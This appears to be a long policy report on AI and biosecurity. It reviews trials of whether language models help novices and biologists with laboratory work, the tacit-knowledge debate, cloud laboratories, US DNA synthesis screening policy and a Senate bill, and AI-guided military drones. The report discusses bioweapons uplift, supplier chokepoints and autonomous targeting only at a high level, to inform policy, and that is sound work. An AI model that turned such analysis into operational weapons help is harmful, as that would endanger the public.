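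The trial's own records complicate the view, which the results so far seem to favour, that a lack of practical skill is what holds beginners back. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans presented a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, a US research institute. It studied the step in the DNA task where participants decide which of the supplied materials to use and how to combine them. This step needs no manual skill, because participants do it by reading and comparing information on a screen.

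The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that about 44 had failed at the hands-on work. But many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people had used a wrong combination at their last attempt, and another four had chosen a method that could not work. So 31 people had an unworkable plan. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded (41%) and 17 failed.

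The 41% probably overstates the group's manual skill, because people careful enough to choose the right materials may also be more careful at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans acknowledge that nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with the right materials. Their transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice at this step. The trial therefore does not prove that hands-on skill is the only barrier. Some of the failure came from the 2025 models' wrong answers, and some from the beginners' inability to spot them.

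The computer study makes this more puzzling. Its AI users had their largest lead, 78% against 17%, in a DNA design exercise, yet models of the same generation did badly in the laboratory on broadly the same kind of work. The most likely reason is that the exercise came as a complete, clearly stated problem, while people in the laboratory had to work out what the problem was and which files to give the model. A harness that gave the model the right information might close much of that gap without a better model, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for people who have such a harness.

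### Trained biologists on paper

People who already have laboratory skill are also a concern, because they may need only the missing piece of a plan. Developers have therefore also tested whether models help trained biologists write plans. Experts grade the written plans, but nobody carries them out.

Early studies did not show a clear benefit from AI advice. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the gain in accuracy over internet access alone as mild at most and not statistically significant. On a ten-point scale, the biologists gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25, so people who know more may benefit more from a model. The same review covers a RAND exercise in which teams planned attacks with or without AI. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly.

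Later models did better. Anthropic's 2025 safety report, or system card, for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a 1.97-fold gain for biologists with doctorates who wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with AI scored an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic has also run trials with novices, and Zhang and colleagues note that the gains in those trials contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten people.

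The scores suggest that models are improving at this work, but they come from different tasks and graders, so they can't be combined into a single trend. A plan that scores twice as high also isn't twice as likely to succeed. If one serious mistake is enough to make a project fail, a plan with one fatal error is about as useful as a plan with five until someone finds and fixes every error. A trained biologist is better able to do that than a beginner, so good written advice could help a biologist much more than the Active Site result implies.

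Testing whether AI helps experts in the laboratory is difficult. METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than beginners and that success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Dual-use work by experts also needs closer supervision. Hong and colleagues mention recent demonstrations in which AI systems sped up trained researchers' work, which fits the idea that expertise and help from AI reinforce each other.

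### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The trials bear on an older argument about why weapons programmes fail. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the argument of her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* to AI. She notes that people have claimed that every new technology since the 1980s, from synthetic biology to gene editing, ended the skill barrier, and she expects the claim about AI to be wrong for the same reasons.

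Her main example is a Soviet weapon that an institute in Russia designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was supposed to produce. The plant's staff had extensive written protocols and samples but still could not make the weapon. Getting production to work took five years. The gaps in the staff's knowledge closed only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the plant's equipment, skills and local conditions took three more years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original design.

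Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes from such cases that written instructions leave out much of what their authors know. Some of the missing skill is held by a single person, who may not be aware of it. Some is held by a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some depends on how an organisation arranges its work. On her account, no individual can hold all of this skill, and a chatbot that supplies better instructions adds only to the part that was already written down.

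Her other conclusion concerns integration. A working weapon requires a series of stages, each with its own specialists and its own ways to spoil the product, and someone has to make the stages fit together. Both the American and the Soviet programmes at times met contamination problems they could not overcome. Secrecy also hampers a programme, because the measures that hide the work stop people from learning from one another. She argues that studies miss most of the difficulty if they test only whether AI helps someone with the first stage.

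This leads Ben Ouagrham-Gormley to value export controls, the rules that require a government's permission to sell sensitive goods abroad, even when they fail the usual test of keeping equipment out of the wrong hands. They still make integration harder. A programme that cannot buy openly has to collect its equipment and materials from scattered sources, and the pieces may be incompatible or badly suited to the job. Its staff then have to do extra research to make everything work together, which exposes gaps in their knowledge and can delay or end the programme.

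She makes a similar case for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. Even the prospect of an inspection or a police visit has led programmes to halt work, move equipment and destroy documents. But before regulating AI, she wants scientists to be observed using the tools in real experiments, so that policy is based on what the tools actually do.

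Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, hold nearly the opposite view. They believe assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security, because people can put much of what is called tacit into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry well enough to build a bomb. They also held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance through a demanding piece of laboratory work. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

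In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on SecureBio's laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to harm needs only foundational skills. They think biosecurity policy therefore relies too heavily on attackers being inexperienced. Before chatbots, Revill and Jefferson had already argued that information and communications technology was partly eroding the tacit knowledge barrier.

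The laboratory results don't fully support either side. Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and graded the models' written answers, but nobody in their study had to act on them. Active Site gave beginners newer models with the classifiers off, and the beginners often received wrong advice without noticing. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that people without a background in the field cannot judge what a model tells them. The claim that models could already guide motivated users looks too strong for the typical beginner in mid-2025.

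But one result of the trial fits her argument poorly. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people supposedly learn only beside an experienced colleague. Of the beginners who had only the internet, 55% succeeded within eight weeks without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer. At least some of what scholars call tacit skill can be learned from videos and repeated practice, and AI seems to have sped up the learning in this task.

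The participants were also paid by the hour and were not trying to harm anyone. An attacker with more motivation and more than eight weeks might do better than the average participant, but would have to do without much of what the trial provided. Five of the 76 people without AI and four of the 77 with it completed the core tasks. For an estimate like Righetti's, which starts from how many people have a given background, a few capable beginners matter more than the average one.

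Active Site supplied the building, the equipment and every material, and the tasks were separate exercises, some of them simpler than the real work. No participant had to combine them into one project or build a laboratory. Because the trial left out the obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important, its results neither support nor undermine her view on integration. The evidence for that view is still historical and comes largely from states that wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store and deliver.

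Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a project an attacker needs. If it has to resemble a state programme, with many specialists and several stages, the Soviet experience is a good guide and better advice removes only one obstacle among many. If Jia and colleagues are right that a much simpler project would be enough, an attacker would not need most of the organisational knowledge in her argument, but would still need the kind of individual bench skill that the trial measured. Neither side has shown with public evidence how large the project must be.

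Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes the move from design on a screen to work in the physical world as a significant bottleneck. She cites a 2025 report by the US National Academies, which found that biological AI tools do not necessarily ease it. She also thinks that standardised methods and automation may ease the bottleneck, because software that can run a laboratory would leave less for people to do by hand.

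### How quickly the answer goes out of date

The models in the Active Site trial were already old when the results came out in February 2026. By April, SecureBio had given a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the virology test on which beginners with AI had scored 28% and experts 22%. The model scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

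The gap between results on the computer tasks and at the bench shows that better scores don't guarantee better help. There is still reason to expect some improvement, because Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had caused participants to fail in 2025, and that they coped better with badly worded questions. If wrong advice caused much of the failure, correcting it should help more people complete the DNA task, but it would not help the 17 who failed despite having a workable plan.

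Other recent evidence suggests that AI's laboratory judgement still lags behind its knowledge. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The agents interpreted the past experiments well, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for choosing the next step. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. The test has no human participants and treats the scientists' actual decision as the right one, though another choice might have been just as good. It comes from Gamow Labs, a company working on AI for laboratory experiments. Hall reports a similar pattern among working scientists in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, citing a study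 by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists use AI a great deal, but it helps them less in the laboratory.

The forecasters expect only slow change. Parry and colleagues found that, after the forecasters saw the 2025 result, their median forecast was that 7% of an AI group would finish in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters overestimated AI's help before and may now be underestimating it, but nobody will know without another trial. If a repeat found 25% finishing with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the chance of a very large outbreak at 0.7%, a little over double the original estimate.

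Repeating the trial would cost less than starting over. METR attributes most of the expense to fixed costs such as recruiting participants, so adding another model for them to use is straightforward. The trial also cost less than one widely used biology benchmark, which cost about $2.9 million to build. Skilled staff who can run a laboratory full of beginners for weeks are harder to find than the money. Timing is also a problem, because a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and a careful trial takes much longer.

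METR's proposal for regular trials assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial shows that a model helps more than expected. Safeguards can take months to develop, so developers would need to have the tighter ones already built and tested. With an open-weight model, a trial that finished after the release would come too late for the developer to tighten them.

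## Who could stop a dangerous order once software can run a laboratory?

Companies that make DNA for customers, and the few that run automated laboratories for them, are best placed to stop a dangerous order. DNA makers can see who the buyer is and which sequence they want, while a laboratory operator can see almost the whole experiment. By October 2027, a new US policy will require scientists with federal research money to buy DNA only from makers that check both orders and customers. No federal law yet requires these checks for other buyers.

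Robots could do the lab work that beginners lack the skill to do. In the Active Site trial, 17 people had a workable plan for the DNA task and still failed at the bench. Better advice would not have helped them, but a machine that carried out the plan might have. A beginner who doesn't own such a machine would have to use someone else's, and its owner could refuse.

### What models and robots have done so far

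OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard way of copying DNA in bacteria. Scientists did the bench work, running each batch of eight to ten experiments and then measuring and uploading the results. The model used the best results to propose the next batch. Apart from clarifying questions, nobody steered the model.

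The final method gave 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from one step, where a single round of suggestions improved the yield 36-fold. Another step, which the model revised over five rounds, improved only 2.6-fold.

OpenAI had picked a task that suits a model, with a harmless system, one clear measure of success and a cycle of a day or two. The first screen measured each experiment only once, so many of the best results were partly luck and shrank when the scientists repeated them. For the step with the 2.6-fold gain, OpenAI expects most laboratories to keep using the standard method because it is simpler and more robust. The scientists who carried out the model's ideas had the bench skill that Active Site's beginners lacked.

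Red Queen Bio and its partner Robot on Rails then gave the bench work to a robot. A language model turned a protocol in plain English into robot actions, a vision system located the tubes and plates, and a planning program worked out each movement. One of GPT-5's improved methods beat the standard method by a factor of 2.13 when the robot did the work, and by 2.39 when people did it. But the robot's experiments produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the manual ones. That shortfall hardly matters when comparing two methods, because it affects both, but it would matter to someone who needed the product. The developers had also tuned the robot for this one family of methods.

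Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, gave GPT-5 a much larger facility. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) that GPT-5 designed 36,000 experiments there, using each set of results to design the next. The goal was a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells, and the experiments cut the cost by 40%. Ginkgo now sells access to a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory whose customers order experiments remotely.

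*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a less favorable assessment, noting that Ginkgo's engineers had to adjust the chemical ingredients by hand and that laboratory automation is best at running large numbers of similar experiments. The 36,000 experiments show that a model can direct a suitable facility at large scale, but not that it could direct a project in which each step needs a different technique.

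Software for the design work that comes before laboratory work has also improved. NTI reports that RFdiffusion3, an open-source protein-design program released by the University of Washington in December 2025, is about ten times faster than its predecessor. The experts NTI interviewed described the period as one of refinement rather than fundamental change.

Faster or better design software still produces only a design, and turning that design into something physical requires DNA and a laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, someone must physically make and evaluate an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it has any practical use.

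### Why a cloud laboratory can't yet replace a biologist

Experts told NTI in spring 2026 that cloud laboratories were still largely "monomodular", meaning that each could automate particular workflows but none could move between tasks as flexibly as a human researcher. NTI concluded that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what it can carry out in a laboratory remained a significant constraint. Ginkgo's 36,000 experiments are consistent with this, since all were variations on one kind of work.

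The customer also needs laboratory experience to define an experiment properly and foresee where it may fail, as Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) explain in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a paper for an EU-backed network of think tanks. Active Site's beginners often got these judgements wrong. Remote users also lose the frequent checks that a person in the room can make, and robots can't yet perform every technique.

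Getting started takes money and time too. According to the forum post, contracts with Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the main American operators, reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each operator has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff help the customer adapt a protocol to the machines. This effort is worthwhile for someone who wants to run the same protocol many times, but rarely for someone with a small, unusual project.

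Even a much better cloud laboratory would cover only part of a weapons project. Brockmann and colleagues think it could help with development and testing, but that large-scale production and weaponisation would remain major hurdles. They think it highly unlikely that anyone could use one for military-scale production without detection. They expect a state with a small research team and poor facilities to benefit considerably. A small group would benefit mainly by needing fewer qualified people.

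The number of cloud laboratories depends on the definition. The forum post responded to the writer Rob Reid, who had said on a podcast that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred". The post lists Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo as the three main commercial services. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page describes an April 2025 paper that surveys 15 cloud laboratories worldwide and discusses how they could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. According to the post, those 15 exist, but most seem to be internal platforms that an outside scientist or start-up could not use.

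Fifteen is the better figure for how many organisations have the technology, but the number where a stranger could place an order is closer to three. Both numbers are small enough for a government to contact every operator. Some firms also call themselves cloud laboratories while offering specialised services with more human involvement, and the post would apply the same security principles to all of them. It treats cloud laboratories as a kind of contract research organisation, a company that does experiments for others, usually with human staff.

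The experts NTI consulted expect AI agents and laboratory equipment to become more closely integrated within 6 to 18 months. Over two to five years, they think the most important change could be systems that design molecules, test them and retrain the model in a continuous automated cycle. NTI suggests such systems may remove the need for the laboratory expertise that now limits who can turn a design into a physical product.

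### What a supplier can see

The operator of a cloud laboratory learns a great deal about its customers and their experiments from routine orders. Brockmann and colleagues describe a typical order. The customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment, then plans the experiment in detail in the operator's software. The customer may send in samples or use the operator's stock. While the robots work, the customer can often watch the data arrive and change the instructions. At the end, the operator sends a report and sometimes ships a product.

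The laboratory's operator has the customer's details, the instructions, the materials and the results. The developer of a hosted AI model can see only the conversation. A DNA supplier knows the customer and the sequence but can't see what happens after delivery.

None of them can observe the customer's purpose directly. Operators can ask about it, and the forum post reports that they do, because their staff have to understand a protocol before the machines can run it. The post recommends that operators verify who the customer is and check both the DNA in an experiment and the protocol. It also recommends common standards, so that a customer can't get around one operator's refusal by going to another.

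DNA suppliers see less but have more practice at checking. They look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. Vaccine researchers order these sequences too, so when a supplier finds a match, it has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate reason. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, recommends that customers and suppliers also verify each later recipient of such material and keep records of the transfers.

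Benchtop synthesisers are harder to supervise because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier receives an order for each sequence. Guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends that manufacturers check the buyer and the buyer's institution, get the institution's cooperation in limiting who uses the machine, and track any machine that passes to a new user. Some machines need chemicals that only the manufacturer sells. The Center recommends selling these only to legitimate users, even if nobody checked the owner when the machine was first sold. Repeat sales of these chemicals give the manufacturer more chances to refuse a user after the machine is sold.

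### How the US rules developed

Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary effort. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private groups began looking for ways to prevent misuse. In the mid-2000s, these groups developed screening software for DNA makers. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, now has a common protocol for checking orders and customers.

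In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which came out of President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on buying synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them only from suppliers that followed its rules. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) summarises these rules as six duties. Suppliers had to state publicly or to their customers that they complied, screen orders, screen customers who ordered sequences of concern, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their computer systems.

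The framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. It also left out much of the market, since it set no binding rules for suppliers, manufacturers or customers outside federally funded research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

On May 5, 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the order told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out 15 months after the order's deadline.

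The same order led to a separate policy on high-risk research in July 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy covers plans to create or modify a biological agent in the laboratory, including plans that come out of computer research, if the work meets the government's definition of dangerous gain of function. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Purely computational work, including the development of biological design software, remains allowed unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country the government considers a threat.

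The July policy thus sets its main limit at the point where a design leaves the computer, and it relies on researchers and their funders to respect that limit. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article in which Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, set out the policy's principles. The principles are that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole biomedical field must monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting them.

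### The policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaces the 2024 framework. Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, and those suppliers must send orders through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run simulated attacks on screeners and suppliers.

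Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep the records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, the health and agriculture departments will also cooperate on a public list of certified suppliers. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and may be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing.

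The rules for benchtop machines are the most important addition. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy also requires them to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The screener can therefore check each sequence, much as it would if the customer had ordered the DNA from a company.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes specialists on the new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes the move and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers. He expects a heavy workload for the staff who oversee biosafety at research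 institutions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules cover newly made benchtop machines but not the many already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines.

The policy's largest gap is that, as NTI notes, it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also revise the policy.

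### What Congress could add

A bill in the Senate would cover sellers whoever their customers are. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), also called S. 3741, comes from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States. The two approaches differ in these ways:

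| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | All sellers of synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| How the government tests compliance | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers | Audits, including simulated attacks at random intervals |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding | Damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation |
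| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |
| Status | Phased in until October 2027 | In committee |

The bill contains several measures to protect legitimate users. Suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with good records, and could skip customer checks for products that are clearly harmless. They would submit information about suspect orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy, so that the government or an independent body could review them across companies. These measures would let suppliers spend more of their effort on the few doubtful orders, a quality Anderljung and Hazell call targetedness.

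Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA. FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a control that falls on another industry. The November policy is also such a control, since the Congressional Research Service observes that it places duties on suppliers and customers and not necessarily on AI developers. DNA makers would bear the cost of a law themselves, but those that already screen have a commercial reason to want one, because they compete with companies that save money by not screening.

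The bill has made little progress. Its sponsors introduced it on January 29, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The American Institute of Physics page *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) shows a related House bill, introduced on August 31, in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The House has passed a different bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*.

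Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one bill and pass it early in that Congress. NTI also wants the duties to cover sales to foreign customers, which S. 3741 does not.

### Rules outside the United States

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes screening as a central part of biosecurity policy in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, though this doesn't mean every supplier there is legally required to screen. In other countries, especially poorer ones, many suppliers have no explicit mandate, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue.

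A US law could still affect some of those suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that rules for access to the American market could spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without a treaty. That would work on foreign companies that want American customers, but would do little about those that sell only in their own region.

EU export controls already provide a partial safeguard for cloud laboratories. Brockmann and colleagues explain that a customer or operator may need a licence to send a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical out of the EU. They may also need one to send certain technical information, or an unlisted item if the authorities warn that it could serve a weapons programme. But most cloud laboratory results come from early-stage research, which may qualify for an exemption for basic science, and export rules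 don't apply when the customer and the laboratory are in the same country. Many of the newer companies know little about these obligations, so the paper recommends guidance and outreach aimed specifically at them.

### How good a chokepoint these suppliers are

DNA suppliers come closest to meeting the tests for a chokepoint when a project depends on a new design, because few people can turn a sequence on a computer into a molecule without a supplier or a synthesis machine. The control is weaker when a project does not need new DNA, and Gronvall warns that rules centred on synthetic DNA leave other routes to a dangerous pathogen uncovered. She thinks screening is necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

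There are also many suppliers in many countries. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal that more than 80% of DNA and benchtop companies will screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, while legitimate customers still get cheap and easy access. If suppliers reached exactly those levels and the two figures were independent, about 72% would both screen and catch the test orders. A refused buyer can try another supplier, so the remaining companies would matter more than their share suggests.

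DNA suppliers can recognise a dangerous order more easily than most companies in the chain, because they can compare a sequence with a list and ask the customer about a match. Their tools must keep pace with AI. The Senate bill provides for rapid additions to the list, and NTI wants NIST to include AI-designed sequences when it tests screening systems. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), calls mandatory screening the most important step but only one part of the necessary defences.

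The control will weaken as more laboratories make their own DNA. The new rule for benchtop machines would preserve much of it, but only for new machines that federally funded laboratories buy. Manufacturers will have some influence over old machines because these will gradually wear out or need supplies. A law covering every manufacturer would be much more valuable if Congress passed it before the machines became common, because it could not easily change those already in private hands.

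Cloud laboratories have almost the opposite strengths. There are few of them, and their operators see nearly everything, but a strict rule for operators would prevent little harm today because hardly any project needs a cloud laboratory. A person with bench skills can do the work by hand. The rule would matter more if robots became flexible enough to do a beginner's bench work, because people without laboratory skills would then depend on operators who can inspect their orders. That would last only until such robots became cheap. Small pipetting robots and free software to control them already exist, but according to the forum post, they support few kinds of instrument and their owners still need to understand the biology.

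The post supports building safeguards for cloud laboratories now, although it does not rank them among today's main biological risks. Operators still deal with each customer individually, so asking a few more questions about identity and purpose would add little work. Introducing those questions would be much harder once customers could open an account and order an experiment in a few minutes.

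## What limits AI-guided drones: the software, the parts or the people who combine them?

In the war in Ukraine, the work of combining software and parts, testing the drones at the front and training people to use them has limited AI-guided drones more than the software or the parts themselves. The image-recognition programs are small and freely available, and they run on ordinary commercial computers. Export controls can make these drones more expensive and slow their production, but they have not stopped Russia from building them. Cartels and insurgents use many more armed drones than they did two years ago, but there is little public evidence that AI is the reason.

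Failed tests are also less of a setback for drone builders than for people working in a laboratory. The cheapest military drones cost a few hundred dollars, so their makers can afford to lose many while finding out what works.

### What the software in a drone does

Most small drones have a pilot who watches video sent back over a radio link. An enemy can jam that link, along with the satellite signals that tell the drone where it is. Onboard AI lets the drone fly some or all of the way without help. It can estimate the drone's position from onboard sensors, pick out objects in the camera's picture, and steer the last stretch towards an object already chosen. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes standalone Ukrainian software that does all this on many kinds of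 drone.

Image recognition is a narrow kind of AI that can't hold a conversation or plan a project, but a drone doesn't need it to do either. Developers train a neural network on many pictures in which people have marked the objects of interest, adjusting it until its answers match the marks. Given a new picture, the network outputs the location and a score for each thing it finds, and the developer decides how high a score must be to count. Ecologists use the same method to count animals in aerial photographs.

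The network's mistakes matter most when real targets are rare. Suppose a camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles. If the network detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, it will flag 9 military vehicles and about 20 other things. A person checking the video could reject most of the 20, but no one can do that for a drone that has lost its link. These numbers are invented, and a real network's error rates would change with the weather, the season and the landscape, so part of the integrator's work is to keep collecting new pictures and retraining the network.

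A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, would be unsuitable for guiding a drone. It runs in a data centre, and the jamming that makes onboard AI useful also cuts a drone off from distant computers. Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, another CSIS study, that a drone's computer must be small, light and low-power, which rules out the most advanced chips. Limits on releasing frontier models would therefore hardly affect this use of AI.

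General-purpose models do have a role elsewhere in Russia's armed forces. Bondar reports that Russian developers adapt foreign open-weight models for government and military use, including Llama and Mistral from Western companies and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Russia's national AI strategy, updated in February 2024, names the United States and China as the world leaders and focuses on applying methods that others have developed. A general-purpose model might also help a drone maker indirectly by writing the code that connects a camera to the flight controls, which would do some of the integrator's work.

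### Four Russian projects

Bondar's study relies entirely on public information, including Russian strategies and laws, official statements, and more than 150 Telegram channels, some of them semi-closed groups of engineers and volunteers who supply the army. She checked her findings in interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists on the Russian military. Her four case studies cover drones built in the same country during the same war, so comparing them gives a rough test of what separates success from failure.

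Kronshtadt, a private company that depended on state contracts, had the most ambitious plans. From 2021 it promoted groups of drones that would divide up tasks among themselves under a single operator. Ukrainian specialists who examined its downed Orion drones did not find the advanced onboard computing that such AI would need. Bondar found no public evidence that the group system ever reached the front, and the Ukrainian soldiers she consulted had not seen it either. She concludes that it probably never got past the design stage, since Russia readily tries out unfinished systems in combat. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

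ZALA Aero makes drones for civilian agencies and the army. Its image-analysis software, IRRA, is used to look for faults in energy installations and to map fires and floods. An operator of the company's Lancet, a drone that carries a warhead into its target, told an interviewer that an AI feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. Bondar infers from the similar name that the civilian and military drones share software. This is plausible, since a company has good reason to reuse its own code, but the similar name is weak evidence. She is more sceptical of a report that the Lancet hit a fast-moving Ukrainian naval drone by itself. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked more like that of a human-controlled drone.

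The Molniya drone began in the workshops of civilian volunteers. After it proved useful at the front, the Russian state paid for mass production. A person selects the target and the software then follows it, even if the radio link fails. According to Bondar, the software tracks something that moves and stands out from its background, without recognising what it is. This takes much less computing than deciding whether an object is a tank.

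Every mass-produced version now includes this simple software. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, and versions with better cameras and a satellite link cost about $5,000, against an estimated $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million in total, compared with $20 million for the Lancets.

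The project with the most ambitious AI was used least at the front, while one with very basic AI became a mass product. All the companies could draw on the same published research, so a shortage of software is unlikely to explain the difference. Molniya's makers had a modest aim and got quick feedback from soldiers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an Orion is a large, long-range aircraft that is expensive to lose, while a Molniya is small and disposable. Some of Molniya's success also reflects the state's decision to fund it once the design worked.

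### How strong is the evidence for drones that choose their own targets?

The fourth project is the V2U, a drone that may find and attack targets without human involvement after launch. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Some of the evidence comes from wreckage and some from behaviour seen from the ground or on video.

The firmest evidence comes from wreckage. V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for a mobile-phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have steered them after launch. The drones also carried a computer powerful enough to run image recognition, and their makers reportedly used a published neural network that they had trained further.

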